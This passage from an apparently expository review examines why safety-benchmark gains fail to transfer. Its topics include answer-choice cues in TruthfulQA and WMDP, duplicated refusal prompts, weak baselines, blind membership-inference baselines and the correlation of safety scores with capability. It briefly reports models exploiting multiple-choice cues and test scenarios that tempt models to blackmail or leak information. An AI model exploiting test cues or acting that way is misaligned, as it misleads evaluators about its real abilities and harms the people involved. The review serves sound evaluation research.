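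Repeated fitting is necessary because removing pairs changes which cues are most useful. When Namjoo and colleagues scored the pairs once and removed them in that order, the AUC never fell below 0.583. The full algorithm lowered the AUC from 0.715 to 0.528 and kept 476 of the 790 pairs, including 89 it had removed and then restored. The classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

A low AUC is expected because pairs were removed until this classifier failed, and it rules out only cues that the six features can detect. Other cues can remain, as they did in GoldenSwag, an earlier cleaned subset of the commonsense benchmark HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the answer options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but when Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the options, it reached 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

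Pruning also changes what the benchmark covers. The algorithm kept 78 of the 100 pairs in TruthfulQA's general "Misconceptions" category, but only 3 of 16 on nutrition and 1 of 10 on politics. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal exam questions, warns that deleting the items that contain a cue alters the measurement, while removing the cue from every item leaves it intact.

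Rewriting the items would preserve the topics, but it can introduce new faults. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to correct writing errors in TruthfulQA items, and the models introduced a new error in more than half of the items. Another option is to drop the answer choices, which removes any cue that depends on comparing them. Chandak and colleagues recommend letting a model answer freely and having a second model check the response against a reference answer.

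### Whether models use the cues

Even if the answers contain a cue, models may not rely on it when they can also see the question. TruthfulQA's creators argued that past scores were probably valid because models performed similarly on the original version, which has four to six answer options, and the new one, which has two. They reasoned that if the extra options had revealed the answers, capable models should have scored higher on the original, but nearly all scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence, since guessing is right half the time with two options and at most a quarter of the time with four to six. The creators still recommended the new version in case future models exploited the original.

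Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, designed a more direct test. They searched six commonsense benchmarks for pairs of questions that could share the same two answer choices, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but had different correct answers. A model that ignores the question can't beat chance on such a pair. They tested 12 models on 820 of these questions, and the models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original benchmarks, although many could beat chance on the originals with the questions hidden. So exploiting the answer choices was not the main reason the top models ranked highly.

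A model that answers correctly without seeing the question can also be using real skill. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the written reasoning of models that saw only the choices. Some of the reasoning relied on shallow cues, such as picking the messiest-looking number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or inferred the missing question.

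*BenchMarker* measures this distinction by having three large commercial models try to answer each item from the choices alone and then guess the missing question. It counts an item as having a shortcut only if the models get the answer right and the question wrong. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but only 6% met this stricter definition. The definition may undercount shortcuts in TruthfulQA, because the answers often repeat the wording of the question. A model can easily reconstruct the question and still choose an answer because it opens with "No".

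Other evidence suggests that newer models benefit from seeing the answer choices. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks with and without choices. Large models that could reason after seeing the choices did significantly better than when they had to answer freely. When models reasoned before seeing the choices, their multiple-choice scores still predicted their free-text performance well. Not all of the advantage from seeing the choices first comes from wording, since a model can also solve an equation by trying each choice.

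For TruthfulQA, the closest evidence on rankings comes from Namjoo and colleagues, who tested 14 open models on the full and pruned sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.915. Dropping pairs at random also changes the ranking. Across 50 random subsets of 476 pairs, the average correlation with the full set was 0.961, and 8% of the subsets fell below 0.915. The surface cues therefore had little clear effect on how these models ranked, though most of the models were small and none was a leading commercial system. The cues could still have raised every model's score without changing the ranking.

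### What methods learn from the data

Surface cues are more dangerous when developers train on the benchmark. Researchers have used TruthfulQA's answers to build methods that detect falsehoods or steer a model away from them. A detector trained on this data can learn to treat negation as a sign of truth, and held-out TruthfulQA data would not expose the mistake because it contains the same pattern.

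Namjoo and colleagues tested this with nine classifiers, each using a different language model's internal representations. They trained each classifier on the full TruthfulQA, on random subsets of 476 pairs, and on the pruned set, then tested it on 131 new pairs about misconceptions in which the usual cues favored the false answer. For a question about juice cleanses, for example, the true answer plainly asserts that healthy organs eliminate toxins, while the false one opens with "Nothing", includes a hedge and is about twice as long. They also used 131 pairs on neutral factual topics, which a model wrote under instructions to ignore style.

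The table gives the average accuracy of the nine classifiers at choosing the true answer from each pair, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Pairs with reversed cues | Neutral pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All 790 pairs | 48.6% | 62.9% |
| Random 476 pairs | 42.9% | 61.4% |
| Pruned 476 pairs | 58.5% | 60.6% |

Five of the nine classifiers improved significantly on the reversed pairs when they trained on the pruned set instead of the full one. SmolLM2-1.7B gained the most, rising from 42.7% to 63.4%. Two of the five remained below chance, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B, which rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. As expected, the classifier that used only the six features got every reversed pair wrong, whichever set it trained on.

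The reversed pairs are an extreme test because real falsehoods seldom combine so many misleading cues. The model that wrote the pairs also sometimes produced convoluted sentences to fit two or three negations into a false statement, which may confuse a classifier for other reasons. The test also favors the pruned data because it reverses the same six features that the pruning targeted. Pruning made some of the nine classifiers less dependent on style, but none changed significantly on the neutral pairs, so it did not make them better at recognizing the truth in ordinary text.

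A scoring rule can create a similar problem even if nobody wrote the answers in two different styles. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines hallucination detectors tested with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. Researchers label an answer a hallucination if the overlap is low, so they can mislabel a correct answer just because it contains extra words. A detector that responds to length then seems to recognize errors. Simple measures of answer length did about as well as some complex detectors.

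On one set of answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model, the detector eRank had an AUC of 0.925 under these labels, and another detector, Semantic Entropy, had 0.836. An AI judge's labels for correctness agreed much better with human reviewers. Under the judge's labels, eRank's AUC fell to 0.678 and Semantic Entropy's to 0.729. eRank went from leading by 8.9 points to trailing by 5.1, a transfer ratio of about −0.6.

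### When a cue hides a gain

Surface cues can also make a safety gain look smaller than it is. Unlearning should lower a model's score on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, but a model without that knowledge can still get some questions right from the wording of the options. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% expected by chance. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually right.

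*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous material from a model's training data, identifies 405 of 1,273 biology questions that three open models all answered correctly from the answer options alone. A model that knew no biology but got those 405 right and guessed on the other 868 would score about 49%. Anyone who expected an ignorant model to score 25% would conclude that a lot of hazardous knowledge remained. The 49% is an upper estimate, because the three models may have used some biology to choose between the options. To address the problem, the study tested models separately on the other 868 questions.

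Not every unlearned model benefits from cues in the wording. The RMU model that Diamant and colleagues tested did no better than guessing on the full set of biology questions, so it evidently no longer used those cues either.

### Repetition and alarming words in refusal tests

Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests have no answer options to compare, but their prompts can be too similar to one another. AdvBench, one of the most widely used, contains 520 prompts. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the similarity between every pair of them on a scale with a maximum of 1. More than 45% of the prompts had a near-identical counterpart (a similarity of at least 0.95), and more than 11% had an almost exact copy (0.99).

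Some repetition is normal when all the prompts concern one subject, but AdvBench had far more than an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of the mathematics problems. HarmBench, another popular refusal test, had much less repetition than AdvBench, with 16% of its prompts duplicated at that threshold.

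A developer gets credit several times for fixing one weakness when a test contains near-copies of the same prompt. If 20 of the 520 prompts ask for nearly the same thing, teaching the model to refuse that request can raise its score by almost 4 percentage points. Near-copies also make a perfect score less reassuring. A model that passes 520 unrelated prompts probably fails on fewer than about 0.6% of such requests, at 95% confidence. If the 520 prompts amount to only 300 separate requests, that limit rises to 1%.

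Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labeling company Labelbox, also found that models' refusals depended heavily on overtly alarming wording. A developer could therefore raise a model's refusal score by making it more sensitive to certain words, but the model would then also refuse more harmless requests containing those words. Refusal tests that include such requests can at least detect this over-refusal.

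## What does a weak comparison method hide?

A safety gain is the difference between two scores, so a developer can enlarge it either by improving the new method or by comparing it with something worse. Suppose a new filter catches 80% of the attacks in a benchmark, and an older filter on its default settings catches 70%. The reported gain is 10 points. If someone then tunes the older filter with equal care and it reaches 79%, only one of those points comes from the new idea:

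reported gain = (new method − tuned baseline) + (tuned baseline − weak baseline)

Testing for transfer may not expose a weak comparison method. Suppose that on the target problem the new filter catches 60% of attacks, the untuned one 50% and the tuned one 60%. The gain over the untuned filter is 10 points on both the benchmark and the target problem, which gives a transfer ratio of 1, but the ratio is 0 when the comparison is the tuned filter, because the new filter has no gain over it on the target problem.

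The missing baseline may be a well-tuned version of the standard method, or a trivial method that ignores the signal the test should measure. It may also be a model's general capability, measured by ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning.

### The standard method, properly tuned

An image classifier trained on photographs often fails on drawings. Researchers in domain generalization try to prevent this by training on several kinds of data, called domains, and looking for patterns that hold in all of them. Their PACS dataset has the same kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a classifier on three of these domains and test it on the fourth.

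By 2020 domain generalization had dozens of algorithms, which their creators had tested with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) compared 14 of them under the same conditions on seven datasets. One of the 14 was plain training, which pools all the images, ignores which domain they came from and minimizes the average error. The researchers tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm and test domain, and ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

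Plain training averaged 66.6% accuracy on the unseen domains. The best alternative, CORAL, which makes the statistics of a network's internal features match across domains, reached 67.5%. Nine of the 13 alternatives did worse than plain training, and none did better by a statistically significant margin.

Some of the earlier gains seem to have come from how the algorithms were compared, not from the algorithms themselves. The RSC algorithm had a published score of 87.8% on PACS, 2.3 points above plain training in this study. Under the shared conditions, RSC scored 85.2% and plain training 85.5%. The network also mattered more than the algorithm. Switching from an 18-layer network to a 50-layer one improved plain training by 3.7 points, about four times CORAL's lead. A researcher who ran a new algorithm on the larger network and copied the baseline from an older paper could therefore report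 a gain of several points even if the algorithm had no effect.

Someone also has to choose among the 20 trained versions of each algorithm, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three rules for doing so:

| Rule for choosing the settings | Plain training | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on spare images from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% |
| Average accuracy when each training domain in turn is left out | 63.2% | 65.0% |
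| Accuracy on images from the test domain | 68.7% | 69.2% |

The last rule requires data that a developer would not have. If a paper used that rule for its new method and the first rule for the baseline, the new method would appear 2.1 points better even if both were plain training. The table also shows CORAL 1.8 points ahead under the middle rule, although the paper's summary gives the largest lead as one point.

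The rule for choosing settings can determine whether an algorithm seems to work. Colored MNIST is a set of handwritten digits whose color helps predict the label in the training domains but is misleading in the test domain. IRM, an algorithm designed to ignore such unstable clues, beat plain training there by 9.9 points when the settings for both were chosen on the test domain. The lead was 0.5 points when the settings were chosen on the training domains. IRM evidently has settings that help, but there was no way to find them from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard an algorithm as incomplete if its creators do not specify how to choose its settings.

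They caution that better implementations of the other algorithms might still beat plain training, and that some of the datasets may be impossible to solve, since it is unclear why a network that has seen only realistic images should recognize cartoons. Many of the algorithms also reduce to plain training at certain settings, such as a penalty strength of zero, so we should expect rough ties.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the penalties many algorithms add make them fit the training data worse, which hurts accuracy everywhere. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as the training error allows. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) says the shared test procedure makes results comparable but warns that it may still leak information about the test data.

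### A method that never looks at the model

A trivial baseline can be more damaging than a well-tuned one because it can show that a test does not measure what its users think. Membership inference is the attempt to tell whether a model was trained on a particular text. Copyright holders could use it to show that a company trained on their books, and auditors could use it to check whether unlearning worked. A simple attack measures how well the model predicts the text, since models tend to predict text better if they have seen it before.

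To test such an attack, researchers need texts that were in the training data (members) and similar texts that were not (non-members). Many developers keep their training data secret or use everything available, so researchers often assemble the two groups after the model is trained. For WikiMIA, a popular test, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 or later. A reader with no access to any model could sort many of these pages by looking for dates.

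Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, did this systematically on eight datasets. Their blind methods use only the text, much as a question-blind classifier uses only the answers. One method looks for dates, another learns which words are more common among members, and a third collects rare words or character strings that almost never occur among non-members. The researchers fitted the word-based methods on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest.

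The table compares the blind methods with the best published attacks, which could query the model. For some datasets, the measure is the share of members caught at a fixed false alarm rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged).

| Dataset | Measure | Guessing | Best published attack | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Caught at 5% false alarms | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg | Caught at 1% false alarms | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
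| LAION-MI | Caught at 1% false alarms | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv, all months against one | Caught at 1% false alarms | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Caught at 1% false alarms | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.5 | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.5 | 0.796 | 0.799 |

On three of the datasets, the blind method is ahead by less than a point, which is close to a tie. But even a tie counts against an attack that can query the model, because it should outperform a method that can't.

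Several datasets were designed to make the two groups alike, but differences remained. The Gutenberg dataset contains only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but Project Gutenberg had changed the preface it attaches to each book, including the ending of a web link from ".htm" to ".html". LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, uses non-member captions translated into English and includes only a subset of non-members that is hard to tell from the members on average, but some members' captions contain stray Cyrillic letters, which the translation software would rarely produce. When the two groups were arXiv preprints posted in consecutive months, papers from the later month were about 25 times as likely to mention GPT-4 or contain a file name from a conference deadline that month.

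Some of the blind methods' success depends on details that a more careful dataset could remove. Without the prefaces, the blind method caught 16.6% of the Gutenberg members, slightly less than the published attack. On BookMIA, the blind method's AUC fell to 0.803, below the published attack's 0.880, when no author appeared in both its training and test data. But the published attacks might have used some of the same details, so their higher scores don't prove that they extracted anything from the model.

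Das and colleagues conclude only that these datasets cannot show whether the attacks extracted anything from the models. If an attack only reads dates, an auditor cannot use it to check unlearning, because it gives the same answer before and after. The researchers recommend testing attacks on models whose developers split the data at random into a training set and a held-out set. Dates and file names then carry no information about membership, so a blind method can only guess, and any success above chance must come from the model.

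### Answer length as a rival detector

*The Illusion of Progress* compared published hallucination detectors with a similarly simple baseline, the length of the model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered questions from three datasets, and an AI judge marked the answers right or wrong. The published detectors try to measure the model's uncertainty. Semantic Entropy, for instance, has the model answer the same question several times and checks how much the meaning varies. The study tested two length measures, the average length of the repeated answers and how much that length varied. The table gives the average AUC over the three datasets.

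| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic Entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| eRank | 0.678 | 0.697 |
| Average length | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length | 0.751 | 0.610 |

On Mistral's answers, Semantic Entropy's AUC was 23 points higher than guessing but only 2 points higher than average length. Average length beat the other four detectors on Mistral but only one of the five on Llama, where variation in length did better. If a researcher picked the better length measure for each model after seeing these results, the comparison would unfairly favor the baseline, just as others have unfairly favored their own methods. Semantic Entropy is the only detector that beat both length measures on both models.

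Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the model's internal representations are across its answers, correlated with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. It may therefore be a compute-intensive way to measure length.

Length is a different kind of shortcut from the dates in WikiMIA. HaluEval's false answers are long because of how its creators built the dataset, but in this study the models wrote all the answers themselves, and their wrong answers still tended to be longer. The study suggests that a model adds detail to keep a false statement coherent and that one error leads to another. If this also happens in ordinary use, length is a legitimate clue that a simple detector could use. That detector would still wrongly flag long, correct answers, and a developer who wanted something better would need a detector that clearly outperforms length.

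### Giving the same answer every time

Some scoring rules reward a method that looks at nothing at all. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines recall (the share of unsafe records caught) with precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct). Always answering "unsafe" gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that are unsafe, so

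F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2π ÷ (1 + π)

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 of 0.690. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 21 models on the benchmark. Five scored below 0.690, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini recognized 97% of the safe records, the highest share of any model, but scored only 0.702. Balanced accuracy averages the share of safe records and the share of unsafe records labeled correctly, so labeling every record unsafe scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

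### General capability as the baseline

When a company releases a larger model, many of its scores improve together. If one of those scores has "safety" in its name, the company can present the improvement as safety progress even if it did no safety work. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this could happen. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on ordinary capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
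2. Combine each model's scores into one capabilities score. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination along which the models differ most.
3. Rank the models by capabilities score and by safety score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

In symbols, model i has the capabilities score

cᵢ = Σ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is its rescaled result on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The researchers used 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and commonsense reasoning, and 26 chat models. This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the models' capability results.

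For n models, the rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is −1 if one ranking reverses the other. If two lists rank five models identically except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of about 0.82 between the mathematics sections of two American college entrance exams, and they count anything below 0.4 as low.

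| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, enough information given | Answering questions about social groups | 0.77 |
| BBQ, too little information given | Not falling back on stereotypes | −0.37 |
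| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Others had little correlation with it, and on a few, more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues found that a benchmark's stated purpose poorly predicted which group it fell into. ANLI and HarmBench both use inputs that people or algorithms designed to make a model fail, but ANLI's correlation with capability was 0.82.

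Even two measures of the same property can differ. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of this, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models, while another measure, RMS calibration error, had one of 0.20. The reason is that the Brier score adds two terms together:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

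Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence. The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has a Brier score of 0.21, while one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time scores about 0.05 (lower is better). Both are perfectly calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely from accuracy.

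### Can a correlated benchmark still matter for safety?

A benchmark can correlate with general capability and still measure something that affects people. If a larger model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are better informed, whether or not its developers were working on truthfulness. The gain may also transfer to ordinary use.

Ren and colleagues largely accept this, but they argue that a property that improves whenever models become more capable will probably keep improving without special attention, so safety researchers would do more good by working on problems that persist or get worse. They also deny that improving one property makes AI safer overall, since the same increase in capability gives a model more hazardous knowledge. They would let companies claim safety progress only for methods that improve safety more than they improve other abilities.

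That reply is convincing about credit and priorities, but it doesn't establish whether the benchmark is valid. Neither a high nor a low correlation shows whether a safety score is right. For example, a benchmark with random scores would have a correlation near zero.

The correlation is also more informative about comparisons between models than about comparisons between methods. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the Brier score may fairly compare two calibration methods applied to the same model. But they doubt that researchers will keep to such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, because using a bigger model is an easy way to raise the score.

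Another possible explanation for the high correlations is that newer models tend to have had both more computing power and more safety training, so the two could rise together without one causing the other. For TruthfulQA, this can't fully explain the correlation, because it was still 0.70 among 27 base models, which had not yet been trained to be chat assistants.

### Later tests of the capability link

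Two studies from 2026 revisited the question with newer models or more benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. The models' ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks. This fits the 2024 result for BBQ questions that supply enough information. Ren and colleagues had already criticized Google DeepMind for presenting that version of BBQ as a safety measure. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

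They also found that safety benchmarks on the same subject often ranked the models quite differently. So two bias benchmarks may measure different things even after the effect of capability is subtracted from both.

Wang and colleagues came closer to repeating the capability check, using models released in 2024 and 2025 and benchmarks for AI agents. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. (Ren and colleagues had classed GPQA as a safety benchmark because its creators made it for research on supervising AI systems that know more than people do. Its correlation with capability was 0.78.) Whether R-Judge measures capability depends on which of its scores one uses. Its F1 score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, but the share of safe records that a model recognized had a correlation of only 0.16.

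Testing few models also makes these correlations imprecise. That 0.16 comes from 20 models, and the same correlation was 0.85 on the first nine that Wang and colleagues tested. Even with 26 models, as in the 2024 study, sampling error alone means that a measured correlation of 0.4 could reflect a true correlation anywhere between about 0 and 0.7. The true uncertainty is greater because several of the models come from the same developers. We can be much more confident in the correlations near 0.8 than in the distinction between "low" and "moderate" ones.

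Some safety scores contain information beyond capability. After adjusting for MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.72 between a model's safety on AgentHarm and its resistance to jailbreaks on a separate test, though the plausible range ran from 0.17 to 0.97. More capable models can also score worse on safety. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* notes preliminary evidence from several other benchmarks that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave. A real safety gain in a larger model could therefore go unnoticed because it only offsets what the extra capability made worse.

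### What a sufficient set of baselines would contain

The right comparisons depend on the claim. For a company that says its new filter protects an AI agent from prompt injections better than existing ones do, they would include:

- **A standard filter.** It should use the same underlying model and training data as the new one, with the same number of tuning attempts and the same rule for choosing among them.
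- **Filters that cannot recognize an attack.** One blocks everything, one blocks nothing, and one sees only features such as a message's length, date or source. If blocking everything gets the top score, the benchmark needs more harmless messages or a different scoring rule.
- **The same agent without a filter.** The company should report how well the agent does its ordinary work with and without protection, because an agent that can no longer follow complicated instructions will also fail to follow an attacker's.

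If the company compares two different agents instead of two filters on one agent, it also needs to estimate how safe it would expect each agent to be, given the agent's general capability. Effective robustness makes the same kind of adjustment for an image classifier's ordinary accuracy. Estimating expected safety requires results from many other agents, ideally from different developers.

The relevant gain is the new filter's lead over the best of these baselines. Picking the highest of many noisy baseline scores is slightly unfair to the new filter, because that score may be partly due to luck. The company can avoid this by choosing the strongest baseline on tuning data, then comparing it with the new filter on test data.

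Most of these comparisons require little compute. The score for a constant answer takes one line of arithmetic, and a classifier that uses only message length can train in seconds. Tuning the standard method takes more, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that running more than 20 random trials per algorithm did not significantly improve their results.

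## Do these features predict failure or only explain it afterwards?

Most of the evidence about the six warning signs comes from benchmarks that failed. Researchers have little reason to re-test a benchmark they trust, and a re-test that confirms the original result probably gets less attention than one that overturns it. Once a gain has disappeared, researchers can also easily find a flaw to blame, because most benchmarks have several. So a list of failed benchmarks and their flaws doesn't show that the flaws could have predicted the failures.

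### What a collection of failures leaves out

An invented example shows why the successes matter. Suppose that 40% of safety benchmarks fail to transfer, and that a certain feature is present in 80% of the failures and 60% of the successes. Out of 100 benchmarks, there would be:

| | Gain failed to transfer | Gain transferred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| Feature absent | 8 | 24 | 32 |

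Of the 68 benchmarks with the feature, 32 (47%) fail, so seeing the feature should raise the estimated chance of failure only from 40% to 47%. A reviewer who rejected every benchmark with the feature would stop 32 bad ones but lose 36 good ones, and would still miss the 8 failures that lack it. Not finding the feature would be more informative, since it lowers the estimated chance of failure to 25% (8 of 32).

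Now suppose that a researcher studies only the 40 failures. The feature is present in 32 of them, which looks damning. But it would look just as damning if only 20% of the successes had the feature, and in that case seeing it would raise the chance of failure to 73%. The general rule is

odds of failure after seeing the feature = odds before × (share of failures with the feature ÷ share of successes with it)

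A collection of failures supplies only the top half of that fraction.

Small collections can mislead even if nobody selects them for failure. Wang and colleagues compared how well AI models recognized safe records on R-Judge with how well they avoided harmful tasks on AgentHarm. Among the first seven models, the rank correlation was −0.64, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, it was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the same 18, about a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

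### Signs that occur together

The table shows which warning signs were present in each of eleven cases where a gain shrank or disappeared. Some entries are judgment calls because a benchmark can have a feature to a greater or lesser degree.

| Case | Single pair | No held-out family | Tuning on test-like data | Static attacks | Surface cues | Weak baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detectors tested on two image datasets | • | • | • | | | |
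| Malicious-prompt filters under cross-validation | | • | • | • | • | |
| Unlearning methods on TOFU and WMDP | • | • | • | • | • | |
| Training on blackmail-like scenarios | | • | • | | | |
| Methods optimized on one prompt-injection benchmark | | • | • | • | | |
| Image-classifier defenses from 2018 | | | | • | | |
| Prompt-injection filters on AgentDojo | | | | • | • | |
| Truth classifiers trained on TruthfulQA | | • | • | | • | |
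| Hallucination detectors scored with ROUGE | | | | | • | • |
| Domain-generalization algorithms | | | • | | | • |
| Membership inference on WikiMIA | • | • | | | • | • |

Seven cases have no held-out family, seven involve tuning on test-like data, and six have both features, so this table can't show which of the two caused the failures. Every case with a single pair of datasets also lacks a held-out family. The image-classifier defenses are the only case with just one sign, static attacks, so the evidence against that feature is the easiest to interpret. The unlearning benchmarks have five signs, so their failure provides little evidence about any one of them.

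Overlap also limits what a reviewer can learn by counting signs. If all six signs had the invented 80% and 60% rates and occurred independently, finding all six would raise the chance of failure from 40% to 79%. If they always occurred together, finding all six would be no more informative than finding one, and the chance would rise only to 47%.

Controlled experiments, such as Lee and Kang's comparison of detectors on seen and unseen outlier datasets, avoid some of this problem by changing one feature and keeping the rest fixed. They are good evidence that a feature can inflate a score, but they don't show how often benchmarks with that feature fail, which a reviewer needs to know.

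### Test sets that survived years of reuse

In 2018, ImageNet had at least two warning signs. Researchers had spent years choosing models and settings by their scores on the same test images, and the benchmark had no held-out family. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test set, the models' scores fell, but their ranking stayed nearly the same.

Recht and colleagues considered three explanations for the lower scores: chance, overfitting to the old test images, and a difference between the old images and the new ones. Chance was too small, since with 10,000 new images it accounts for only about a point in either direction. If overfitting were the main cause, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because their developers had more test results to learn from. The researchers found the opposite when they fitted a line to the results for each benchmark:

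CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The slope of each line is in effect an average transfer ratio, about 1.7 for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

The remaining explanation was a difference between the images. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers whether each candidate image showed the object in its label, and had matched the new ImageNet images to the old ones by the share of workers who said yes. They also built two more test sets from the same candidates, using images with higher agreement. As agreement rose across the three sets, average accuracy went from 11.8 points below the original on the matched set to 3.2 points below, and then to 2.1 points above.

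Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. Recht and colleagues had shown each image to only about ten workers, so some difficult images got high agreement by luck. Similarly, if someone flips many fair coins ten times each, a few will land heads every time and look rigged. Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers and found average agreement of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only about 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The rebuilt test had made ImageNet scores look less reliable than they were, so an apparent failure to transfer can also come from a flaw in the new test.

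Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reusing the test set did so little harm. Researchers may learn too little from each test score to fit the test closely. Or the models may be too similar to fit different quirks in the test images, since researchers train them in much the same way on the same data. The experiment could not separate these explanations or rule out overfitting that lowered every model's score by the same amount.

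Machine-learning competitions allow a cleaner test. Kaggle, a competition website, usually splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores decide the winner. Because the split is random, neither part should be harder than the other, so a lower private score points to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two scores in 120 competitions that had at least 1,000 submissions each.

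The closest analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, public and private scores differed by less than 2 points on average, and either was about as likely to be higher. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and showed little sign of overfitting, even among the top 10%. Gaps were often larger than chance would produce, but they were usually small.

Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly. The other four had very little test data: one had a public set of 90 examples, two had private sets of 100 and 209, and one had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to protect against overfitting. They also conclude that differences between datasets may be a bigger problem than reusing test data.

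Methods developed on one benchmark can carry over to quite different ones, too. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, took 20 methods for answering questions about a passage of text, all of which their creators had originally tested on a benchmark called SQuAD. They retrained and tested each method on other benchmarks, 32 in all, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ:

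τ = (pairs of methods in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 0.8 means that two benchmarks rank 90% of model pairs in the same order. SQuAD's τ with five other human-written benchmarks ranged from 0.77 to 0.94, even though some of them tested arithmetic or required combining several facts.

The gains did not carry over to bAbI, whose questions a program generates from a simulated toy world. Agreement was also lower for ReCoRD, whose creators had removed every question that one strong model answered correctly. Liu and colleagues point out that a system trained only on SQuAD does poorly on other benchmarks. Where gains did carry over, they were one method's advantage over another after both were retrained on the new data. A company can't retrain on attacks it has never seen.

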